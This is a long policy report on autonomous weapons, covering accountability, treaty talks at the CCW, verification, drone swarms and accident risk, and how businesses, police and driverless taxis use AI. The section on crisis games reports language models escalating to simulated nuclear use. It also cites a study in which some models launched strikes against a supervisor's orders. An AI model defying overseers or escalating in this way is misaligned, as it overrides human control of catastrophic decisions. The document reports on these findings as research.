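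A more practical worry is that many people each contribute a little to a strike. One engineer sets the confidence threshold, another picks the training images, an analyst supplies the map and an officer draws the search area. After the strike on the school in Minab, staff, database managers and the software company could all blame someone else, although people had approved every step. Autonomous weapons would involve even more people. An army can partly correct this by naming one officer who must answer for each launch.

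Sparrow's argument is strong against weapons whose behaviour no commander can foresee, but much weaker against a weapon that finds and attacks tanks within narrow limits.

### Death by algorithm

Another objection applies even to a weapon that never makes mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that delegating the decision to kill to a machine could violate human dignity. On this view, whoever kills should at least recognise the victim as a human being and be able to hesitate or show mercy, whereas a machine matches sensor readings to a profile. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called autonomous weapons "merciless" in his message to the November 2026 conference, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

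Critics of the argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity ask why other remote killing does not violate it in the same way. Gunners who shell a trench 20 kilometres away never see the people in it. A cruise missile cannot show mercy, and a person killed with a bayonet does not obviously die with more dignity than one killed by a drone.

Critics can answer that the gunners' commander at least decided to fire on the soldiers in that trench that day. If a drone searches for anyone who looks like a soldier, no person has decided to kill the particular man it hits. That difference is real, but landmines also differ from artillery in this way, because they kill whoever meets a condition. Opponents of landmines relied mainly on the simpler argument that mines kill and maim civilians for decades after a war ends.

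The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that select people as targets. It has little force against a drone that destroys radars or empty tanks. Even for weapons that target people, it won't convince readers who think soldiers have no right to be killed by a human rather than a machine, and nothing in the law of war clearly gives soldiers that right.

### Arkin's case for machines

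The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might eventually behave better than soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that a robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and that because it does not need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until the target is clearly identified, even if it is destroyed while waiting. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against coded rules and block any that broke them.

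Human soldiers set a low standard for robots to meet in some respects. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A robot could record everything and report it. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command made a blunter case for robots in 2005: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

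A machine without fear lacks one cause of unlawful killing, but it can still kill unlawfully if it misinterprets the scene. An ethical governor might contain the rule "do not attack people who are surrendering", but the rule has no effect unless other software first recognises the surrender. In the valley, the software would have to detect the muddy red cross, the raised hands beside the tank and the people behind the market wall. If it detected only the tank, the machine would attack, even without malice.

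An army of machines would not start a massacre out of rage, but it would carry out an order for one. A human soldier can refuse or intervene. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they went on killing. The drones in the reported test near Chasiv Yar had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and there was no soldier in the loop who could refuse.

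Arkin has never claimed that existing machines meet his standard, and he has supported a moratorium until they do. Researchers could test his hypothesis by giving soldiers and software the same scenes, including surrenders and ambulances, and comparing their errors. Until someone publishes such a comparison for realistic conditions, his case is plausible for targets like missiles, radars and tanks in open country, but speculative for infantry.

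### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

All three arguments are strongest against weapons that behave unpredictably or select people as targets. The best-supported proposal for new law, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target people directly, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions, according to Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026). Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on use near civilians. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

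The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asks for much the same, but its ban would cover weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Together with Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, it called on governments to negotiate a new protocol to the CCW within a year that would prohibit some systems and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

The drone in the valley targets vehicles, so the ICRC's version would probably not ban it if tests showed that it behaves predictably. But the drone as launched would not meet the restrictions. The commander would have to move the search area away from the village, shorten the flight and keep some way to stop the drone. If jamming made it impossible to stop the drone, she could not send it. This is partly why governments that expect heavy jamming dislike the proposal.

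The bans would be hard to draft. The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). But every recognition program makes some errors that nobody foresees, so a treaty would need to define how much unpredictability is too much. It could require that commanders be able to foresee a weapon's effects in the conditions where they plan to use it, which would make the ban depend on testing. It would also be hard to separate weapons that target objects from weapons that target people. A tank has a crew, a truck may carry 20 soldiers, and a software update could enable a weapon designed to find vehicles to recognise people.

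The most useful distinction for a treaty is probably between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects. Software recognises a tank far more reliably than it tells a soldier from a farmer or a fighting soldier from a surrendering one. The Pentagon already treats targeting people as riskier. Its exemption for supervised defensive weapons covers attacks on equipment but not on people.

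### The case for existing law

Russia, Israel and the United States, the main opponents of a binding treaty, have a better argument for relying on existing law than campaigners usually admit. The law already prohibits weapons that an army cannot aim at a military target, attacks that cause excessive civilian harm, and attacks on people who are surrendering. These rules apply whatever the technology. If the commander in the valley launches her drone without caring who else uses the road, she already breaks the law. Additional Protocol I also requires its parties to review whether each new weapon is lawful before using it, and the United States conducts such reviews under its own policy.

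Supporters of this view also worry about setting the rules too early. *Warfare* notes that it is difficult to ban or regulate technologies that may look very different in five years. A ban written around the faults of today's software could outlaw a future weapon that kills fewer civilians than artillery does. And if only the more law-abiding governments joined the treaty, it would not restrain the armies most likely to misuse these weapons.

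Existing law therefore applies to autonomous weapons, but its general rules may not give a commander enough guidance. The protocol doesn't specify whether six hours is too long, how large a search area may be or whether she must keep a link to the drone. Each government answers such questions by itself, mostly in secret, and an army that wants an aggressive answer can usually find one. Specific rules would also be easier to teach to a drone crew than a balancing test. The ICRC has argued that an agreement should explain how existing law applies to these weapons and add measures tailored to them, which seems sensible.

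The dispute also extends to vocabulary. "Meaningful human control," as defined in the glossary, means that a person must understand a weapon's use of force and be able to limit it. During the March 2026 talks, the American delegation reportedly opposed the phrase "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The American wording sets a much weaker requirement, because a commander could show good faith and care in launching a weapon that she cannot stop.

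### From the first talks to 163 votes

The CCW's members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention appeals to campaigners because the main military powers belong to it, but its consensus rule in practice lets any one member block a decision.

For most of the decade the experts produced principles and reports. In 2023 the members told them to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The experts' *Rolling text* (2025) set out wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus", on the understanding that no part was settled until the whole text was.

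Support for turning this draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). WILPF, the peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, reported that the number passed 70 during one week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. By August, the supporters included 66 CCW members, slightly more than half of the total, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, their chair said in a United Nations transcript.

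In October the question went to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Every UN member belongs to the committee, and one country cannot block a vote. A resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons received 163 votes in favour and 5 against. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no. Nine countries abstained, among them China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

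Such resolutions are not binding, and many of the 163 have no advanced weapons industry to protect. Still, the vote shows that very few governments oppose negotiations. It also shows a change in American policy, because in December 2024 the United States voted for a milder resolution, passed by 166 to 3, that called for informal consultations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members meet every five years to review the convention, and the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations. The conference stalled before noon on the first day when Russia blocked the agenda, objecting to letting observers such as the European Union and civil society groups take part in the debate. The conference then met in private for much of the week, and procedural disputes prevented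 any formal review of the convention.

Around 100 countries backed legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The most detailed account of how the text changed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold, who relied partly on what delegates told him, writes that the majority began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but that by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

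On Friday the supporters of a treaty repeatedly accepted weaker wording. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and then the phrase about a presumption was cut. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

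The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The instrument will cover how to apply and implement the law of war for autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

It is fairly clear who blocked what. Several news organisations report that Russia objected to the agenda, and Reuters says Russian opposition weakened the outcome. The claim that Russia rejected particular words rests mainly on Løvold and his sources. The United States opposed a binding mandate, but reporters link the country to fewer specific changes. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text. Israel also opposed binding rules, though its role on the last night is not well documented.

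Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", which is the more accurate description. Opponents agreed to continue talks they had already attended for 12 years, and they kept a veto over the instrument's content, legal form and adoption.

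### Lasers, landmines and other routes

The CCW has produced a ban before, a 1995 protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Its members agreed on it before any army had used such lasers widely. The major powers gave up little, because lasers that measure distances or guide bombs remained legal and armies had plenty of other ways to stop a soldier.

Autonomous weapons are much harder to ban than blinding lasers because armies already use them and expect to use more. A narrow ban on weapons that select people as targets would resemble the protocol on blinding lasers more than a general ban would. But it would still deprive both armies in Ukraine of weapons they might value, since much of the fighting there consists of drones hunting infantry.

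States that lose patience with the CCW talks could follow the model of the landmine ban. In May 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate one outside the convention, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The treaty's members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines, and the treaty made using such mines embarrassing even for some countries that never joined.

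In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the same treaty because they feared a Russian invasion. A ban that members leave when they feel threatened still has some value in peacetime, but it may fail when they most want to use the weapon.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the Ottawa route or ask the General Assembly to start negotiations, an option that Stop Killer Robots named before the conference. Either would remove Russia's veto but would not make Russia or the United States join, and their autonomous weapons are among those that matter most. Supporters therefore have to choose between a weaker text that the two countries might accept and a stronger one that they would at first ignore. After November, the stronger text looks more worthwhile, because neither country shows much sign of accepting binding limits through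 the CCW by 2028.

### How anyone would check

Governments will also ask how they would catch a rival that cheats on a treaty. Inspectors can count landmines and watch an army blow them up, and a blinding laser is a physical device with few other uses. But autonomy is often a setting, so the same drone, with the same camera and computer, may wait for a pilot to choose a target one day and choose its own the next. An inspector who examined it on the first day would have found nothing wrong, and no army would let foreigners read its targeting code.

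Rules on how long a drone may search and whether an operator must be able to stop it would be easier to check than rules on what it may attack. The size of its battery or fuel tank limits how long it could have searched, and a missing antenna shows that nobody could have stopped it by radio, but neither shows what its software would have attacked.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep secure records of human control over each attack. A record could include the sensor images, the time and the identity of the person who gave the order. A computer would generate a short code from each record, called a hash, that would change if anyone altered any part of it. The army would immediately deposit the hash with an outside body and keep the record secret. If investigators later questioned a strike,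 the army would give them only that strike's record to check against the deposited hash.

This would stop an army from rewriting its account afterwards, and the army would not have to publish its methods. The army could still make a false record or leave out an attack. Investigators would need other evidence, such as wreckage, witnesses and satellite images, to notice a missing entry.

Imperfect verification can still be useful. The laser protocol has no inspections, and the landmine treaty relies mostly on governments' own reports and on researchers from campaign groups. But a government will accept weak checks more readily if a cheating neighbour would gain little. Wreckage may remain the best evidence for some time. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, investigators learned most from a computer that its makers had left unencrypted, but they can easily encrypt future ones.

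## Speed, large numbers and spread

Legal arguments about autonomous weapons usually concern one weapon at a time, but armies plan to use thousands of drones, often against opponents who also have thousands. At that scale, errors that would be rare in one weapon happen regularly, and cheap weapons can wear down expensive defences.

### Labour and cost

According to CSIS, a strike with a first-person-view drone still takes three to six people. Ukraine's average of 200,000 drones a month is about 6,700 a day. If each four-person crew launched ten a day (a rate assumed for illustration), Ukraine would need 670 crews, or nearly 2,700 people. If software flew the drones and each crew needed only one person to prepare them and one to supervise them, the same 2,700 people could launch twice as many. Autonomy would save little more labor than that unless machines also loaded, armed and repaired the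 drones.

The time a supervisor has to assess each attack depends on how close together the drones arrive. If ten drones reach their targets over an hour, she has six minutes for each attack, but only six seconds if they all arrive in the same minute. Commanders will often prefer simultaneous arrivals because defenders find them harder to shoot down.

Factories already produce drones in the necessary numbers. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year, according to Molloy.

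Cheap attackers can exhaust expensive defences. A Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to published estimates. The newest Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, according to US Army budget documents. A battery with 60 interceptors that fired two at each incoming drone would run out after 30 drones. It would have used $240 million of missiles against about $1 million of drones, and would have none left to stop a ballistic missile.

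Comparing prices can mislead, because spending $8 million to save a power station is still worthwhile. The supply of interceptors limits defenders more than their price does, since factories take far longer to replace a Patriot missile than a Shahed. Cheaper defences can also make defending cost less than attacking. Against incoming drones, Ukraine now uses small interceptor drones that reportedly cost a few thousand dollars each. At $3,000 each, 60 interceptors would cost $180,000, much less than the 30 drones they were meant to stop. But interceptor drones need crews and early warning, and they cannot stop ballistic missiles.

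### What makes a swarm

In a swarm, drones exchange information and adjust to one another. If one finds a target, others can join it, and if one is lost, another can take over its task. A hundred drones that fly separately to a hundred sets of coordinates are a large attack but not a swarm. Light-show drones usually follow paths that a computer planned before take-off, so they are usually not a swarm either, though they may look like one.

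Suppose ten drones attack ten missile launchers, and each picks a launcher at random. Each drone misses a given launcher with probability 0.9, so all ten miss it with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average, about 3.5 launchers escape, although there were enough drones for all of them. The attacker would need 22 drones to bring the average below one. A swarm that could divide the launchers among its members would need only ten drones to hit them all, if every drone got through.

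This coordination depends on links between the drones, which jamming can break. It also makes it harder to say who chose the target. Under the Pentagon's definition, the swarm is autonomous if a person marked only the valley, but probably semi-autonomous if the person marked the ten launchers, even though software decided which drone would hit which one.

Most of the large drone attacks in Ukraine probably don't meet this test, because long-range drones mainly fly to preset coordinates and pilots steer most of the short-range ones. Molloy describes a Russian tactic in which a fixed-wing Molniya carries a smaller drone towards the front and releases it. The two aircraft don't need to cooperate after that.

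### Accidents across thousands of weapons

Suppose an army keeps 5,000 autonomous weapons active, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of attacking something it shouldn't. (This rate is hypothetical, as nobody has published a real one.) If failures are independent, the chance that no weapon fails on a given day is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 39%. In general, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is each weapon's daily chance of failure and *n* is the number of weapons.

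| Active weapons | Chance of at least one wrongful attack in a day | Average number in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 15 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 150 |

Engineers would have to cut each weapon's failure rate to about 1 in 500,000 per day to bring the daily chance of at least one failure among 5,000 weapons down to 1%. Showing that they had succeeded would be harder still, because for 95% confidence testers would need around 1.5 million days of operation without a failure, added up across all the weapons they tested.

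Weapons that run the same software are likely to fail in the same situations, because identical programs tend to make the same mistake when they encounter something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of ambulance or an unusual winter fog. A faulty update can also reach every weapon within hours. In July 2024, a single update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide.

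Suppose a shared fault appears on one day in 100 but then makes 50 of the 5,000 weapons attack wrongly. The average is still half a wrongful attack per day, as with independent failures, but a month-long trial of all 5,000 weapons would miss the fault about 74% of the time. When the fault did appear, the victims would see 50 attacks in one day and might well conclude that someone had ordered them. An enemy who discovered the fault could also trigger it.

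An army can reduce this risk by sending updates to a few weapons first, using more than one recognition program and limiting how many weapons are active at once. All of these measures cost money or slow the army down, so they are easier to keep up in peacetime.

### Flash crashes and flash wars

An accident matters more if the other side's weapons respond to it automatically. Suppose two rival states keep armed, uncrewed boats in the same strait. One boat misidentifies a fishing vessel's movement as an attack and fires. A boat on the other side is programmed to shoot back at anything that fires nearby, and the boats around both of them join in as programmed. Only the first boat made an error, but within a minute a dozen have sunk, and neither headquarters has yet reached a senior officer.

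Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the stock-market flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. According to the US market regulators' joint report, an automated program had begun selling a very large number of futures contracts, and high-speed trading programs then passed contracts rapidly among themselves, trading more than 27,000 in one 14-second period. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

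The comparison shows how programs that each work as intended can produce a result nobody wanted. It may even understate the danger, because a battlefield has no equivalent of an exchange that can halt both sides. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the worst trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

But there are good reasons to doubt that such a clash would grow into a war. Unlike trading programs, which can buy and sell almost without limit, weapons have to be within range and run out of ammunition. Armies can also program a weapon to defend itself without joining a neighbour's fight. Above all, leaders would still have to decide what the clash meant. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate.

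A flash crash is a reasonable model for a fast local battle between machines that operate close together, but a poor one for a whole war. The pause after the first clash matters most, and it will be shorter if leaders fear losing their remaining weapons while they wait.

### Crisis games played by language models

Leaders who do pause may ask software for advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same language model run eight invented countries in a 14-turn simulation. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral situation. Most models escalated even from the neutral start, and in rare cases they used nuclear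 weapons.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. They also cite a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a more elaborate game for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. Tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for battlefield use, were fired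 in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident turned a lesser nuclear action into the maximum one. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. Deadlines greatly affected GPT-5.2, which crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

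The rules of Payne's game help explain these results. Each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further, so concessions tended to lose the game. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, which may partly explain why Gemini wrote about its own unpredictability as an asset. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the effects of deadlines are hard to separate from those of the particular scenarios they came with.

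Results depend heavily on how a game is designed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on an even simpler game, a single decision in which launching nuclear weapons always won and the enemy could not retaliate. The prompt presented it as an academic game and did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with the English prompt and in none with the Japanese prompt. Telling it to reason in English raised the rate for the English prompt to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese about the same prompt gave 37%.

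*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions and got far more restrained answers. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened it in 8% to 22%. All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results from it.

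| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Play a crisis of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Avoid losing before time ran out | Every game |
| Touchent | Make one move, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer a multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |

These figures therefore do not measure the chance that an AI system would start a nuclear war. The models faced no consequences, and no government has proposed giving them launch authority. Newer models may also behave differently.

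Comparisons with people are also scarce. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American MBA students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only about 16% to 33% in the second. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, yet mostly explained their choices in terms of cooperation and stability. This suggests that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to how forceful its advice is. The comparison with people is limited because students are not heads of government.

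The strongest finding is that models answer the same question inconsistently. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. This inconsistency is dangerous if a president's staff ask only once, because they won't see that the answer could change. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), although some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

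### Keeping people in nuclear decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in varying terms, that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists them as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two nuclear-armed states are Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

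The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. This commitment is fairly broad because "informing" covers some of the work done before the decision. In May 2024, an American official was still urging China and Russia to make a matching declaration, as The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reported. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

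These governments have been less willing to accept an international text. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command systems, according to *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026). The resolution asks states to publish policies ensuring that such systems stay under human control and cannot start a nuclear decision by themselves. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reports that the major nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution and 44 states abstained. It attributes the opposition to a wish to avoid future constraints.

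SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) says that states have yet to define which specific actions must remain under human oversight. A state could keep its promise that a person will give the launch order and still let software classify an incoming missile or rank the possible responses. In September 1983 Soviet satellites falsely indicated American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because it showed only a handful of missiles and ground radars had not confirmed them. A future officer might have less reason for doubt if software had merged the satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence warning.

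### Armed groups and criminals

Drones have spread much faster than nuclear weapons did. Three countries had armed drones in 2010, more than 40 had them by 2024 and 118 have them now, by Molloy's figures. The last increase is so large that the counts may use different definitions, but the number of countries with armed drones has clearly risen.

Armed groups and criminal gangs also use drones. Islamic State dropped small explosives from commercial quadcopters during the battle of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican cartels have since used similar methods against rivals and police. The Houthi movement in Yemen has attacked ships and distant cities with long-range drones based on Iranian designs. Most of these aircraft had a remote pilot or flew to a fixed point. There is no well-documented case of an armed group or criminal gang using a drone that chose its own human victims.

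One reason is that such groups seldom need autonomy. A gang that wants to kill one rival can fly a camera drone by hand, and it rarely faces the heavy jamming found in Ukraine. Autonomy would be more attractive to a group that wanted to attack many people at once, or to avoid sending a radio signal that could lead police to the pilot.

Software is also easier to copy than a missile. An army may reject a recognition program that often picks out the wrong people, but a group that wants to terrorise a town might accept it. Armed groups could therefore adopt autonomous weapons before they are reliable enough for a careful army. These groups would still need people who could make the weapons work, and a state sponsor seems the most likely source of that help.

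### *Slaughterbots*, nine years later

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge. In the film, a salesman says a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. Campaigners showed the film at that month's CCW meeting in Geneva.

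Scharre replied that defenders could jam, net or shoot down small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He added that a treaty would not stop terrorists from making their own crude weapons. Russell and three co-authors answered that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because one person could launch as many as he could buy, without a pilot for each.

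The film was right that small, cheap drones would kill on a large scale. Molloy estimates that drones cause about 80% of battlefield casualties in Ukraine, and soldiers describe first-person-view drones as their biggest threat. But people still steer most of them, and they are much larger than the ones in the film. The software discussed in published cases looks for types of target, such as vehicles or propane tanks, not named individuals. Nobody has publicly documented an attack by thousands of face-recognising drones, and the best-supported reports of autonomous drone use involve armies, not anonymous killers.

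Scharre was right that countermeasures would appear. Ukrainian and Russian troops hang nets over roads, fit cages to vehicles, and use jammers, guns and interceptor drones. Drones still kill more people at the front than any other weapon, which suggests that defences mostly raise the number of drones needed for each hit. Autonomy would weaken some of these defences. A drone without a radio link has no control signal to jam and no radio traffic to detect, so defenders have to find it by radar, sound or sight and physically stop it.

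Cities are harder to protect from drones than trenches. Police can guard a stadium or a parade with detectors, nets and interceptors for a few hours, but they can't cover every street, and a politician who is protected at an event could still be attacked at home. Police also can't jam drones freely, because the signals may disrupt phones, aircraft navigation or emergency radios.

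## AI in business, policing and border security

Companies use far more AI than armies do, and police forces and border agencies use some of the same kinds of cameras and recognition software as the drones in Ukraine. Companies and these agencies differ widely in how much they let AI act alone. A company's program may answer thousands of customers without anyone reading the replies, whereas a police camera that recognises a wanted man only alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop him.

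### Why some settings move faster

Most of the difference comes from how serious the consequences of an error are, how much the operator controls the surroundings, whether anyone is trying to deceive the system, and who is liable when it does harm.

| Setting | Cost of an error | Control of the surroundings | Deception | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | Usually small and reversible | High | Occasional fraud | The company using it |
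| Driverless taxi | Injury or death | Fairly high, on mapped streets | Rare | The operating company |
| Live facial recognition | A wrongful stop or arrest | Moderate, since police choose the site but not the crowd | Some people cover their faces or stay away | The police force |
| Border surveillance tower | A wasted patrol or a missed crossing | Moderate | Constant, as smugglers adapt | The border agency |
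| Computer security | Stolen data or a shutdown | Low once an attacker is inside | Constant | Mostly the organisation under attack |
| Autonomous weapon | A wrongful death | Low | Constant | The state, though victims can rarely sue |

By these measures, the battlefield is about the worst place for autonomy. Armies are adopting it anyway because people also die without it, for instance when jamming saves an enemy tank that then fires on their troops. A taxi company has no enemy forcing it to hurry, and it can lose its licence over one bad crash. The pace of adoption therefore depends on who suffers the consequences of an error as well as on how serious they are.

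### How many businesses use AI

In the survey period ending on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of American businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The question covers use "in any business function". Until November 2025 it covered only use in producing goods or services, so older figures are not comparable. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. It was about 40% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

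Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues at the consulting firm McKinsey report a much higher figure in *The state of AI in 2026*, with nearly nine in ten respondents saying their organisations regularly use AI in at least one function. But the Census Bureau's sample represents all American businesses, most of which are tiny, while about a third of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents work for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably use chatbots that their employers don't know about.

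The Census figure is the better guide to how common AI is, but McKinsey's survey is more useful for learning what large companies do with it. In that survey, 40% of respondents from the largest organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. That was up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Companies mostly use agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, where staff can often test the work and undo mistakes.

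The financial results are modest so far. 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said it made them personally more productive. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but 14% now report that it did.

Companies also remain liable for what their software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was about C$800, and a company can absorb many losses of that size while it improves a product.

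### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi moves more autonomously than most military drones because nobody steers it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, maps the streets of each service area in detail. The car compares this map with data from its cameras, radar and laser scanners to work out its position, then predicts how nearby people and vehicles will move and chooses a path. If it can't interpret a scene, it can slow down, pull over or ask remote staff for advice, whereas a drone in its final dive has no comparable way to stop.

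By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The second figure is based on few crashes. In the data up to March, Waymo reported a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer serious crashes, which implies about 50 for human drivers and three for its own cars.

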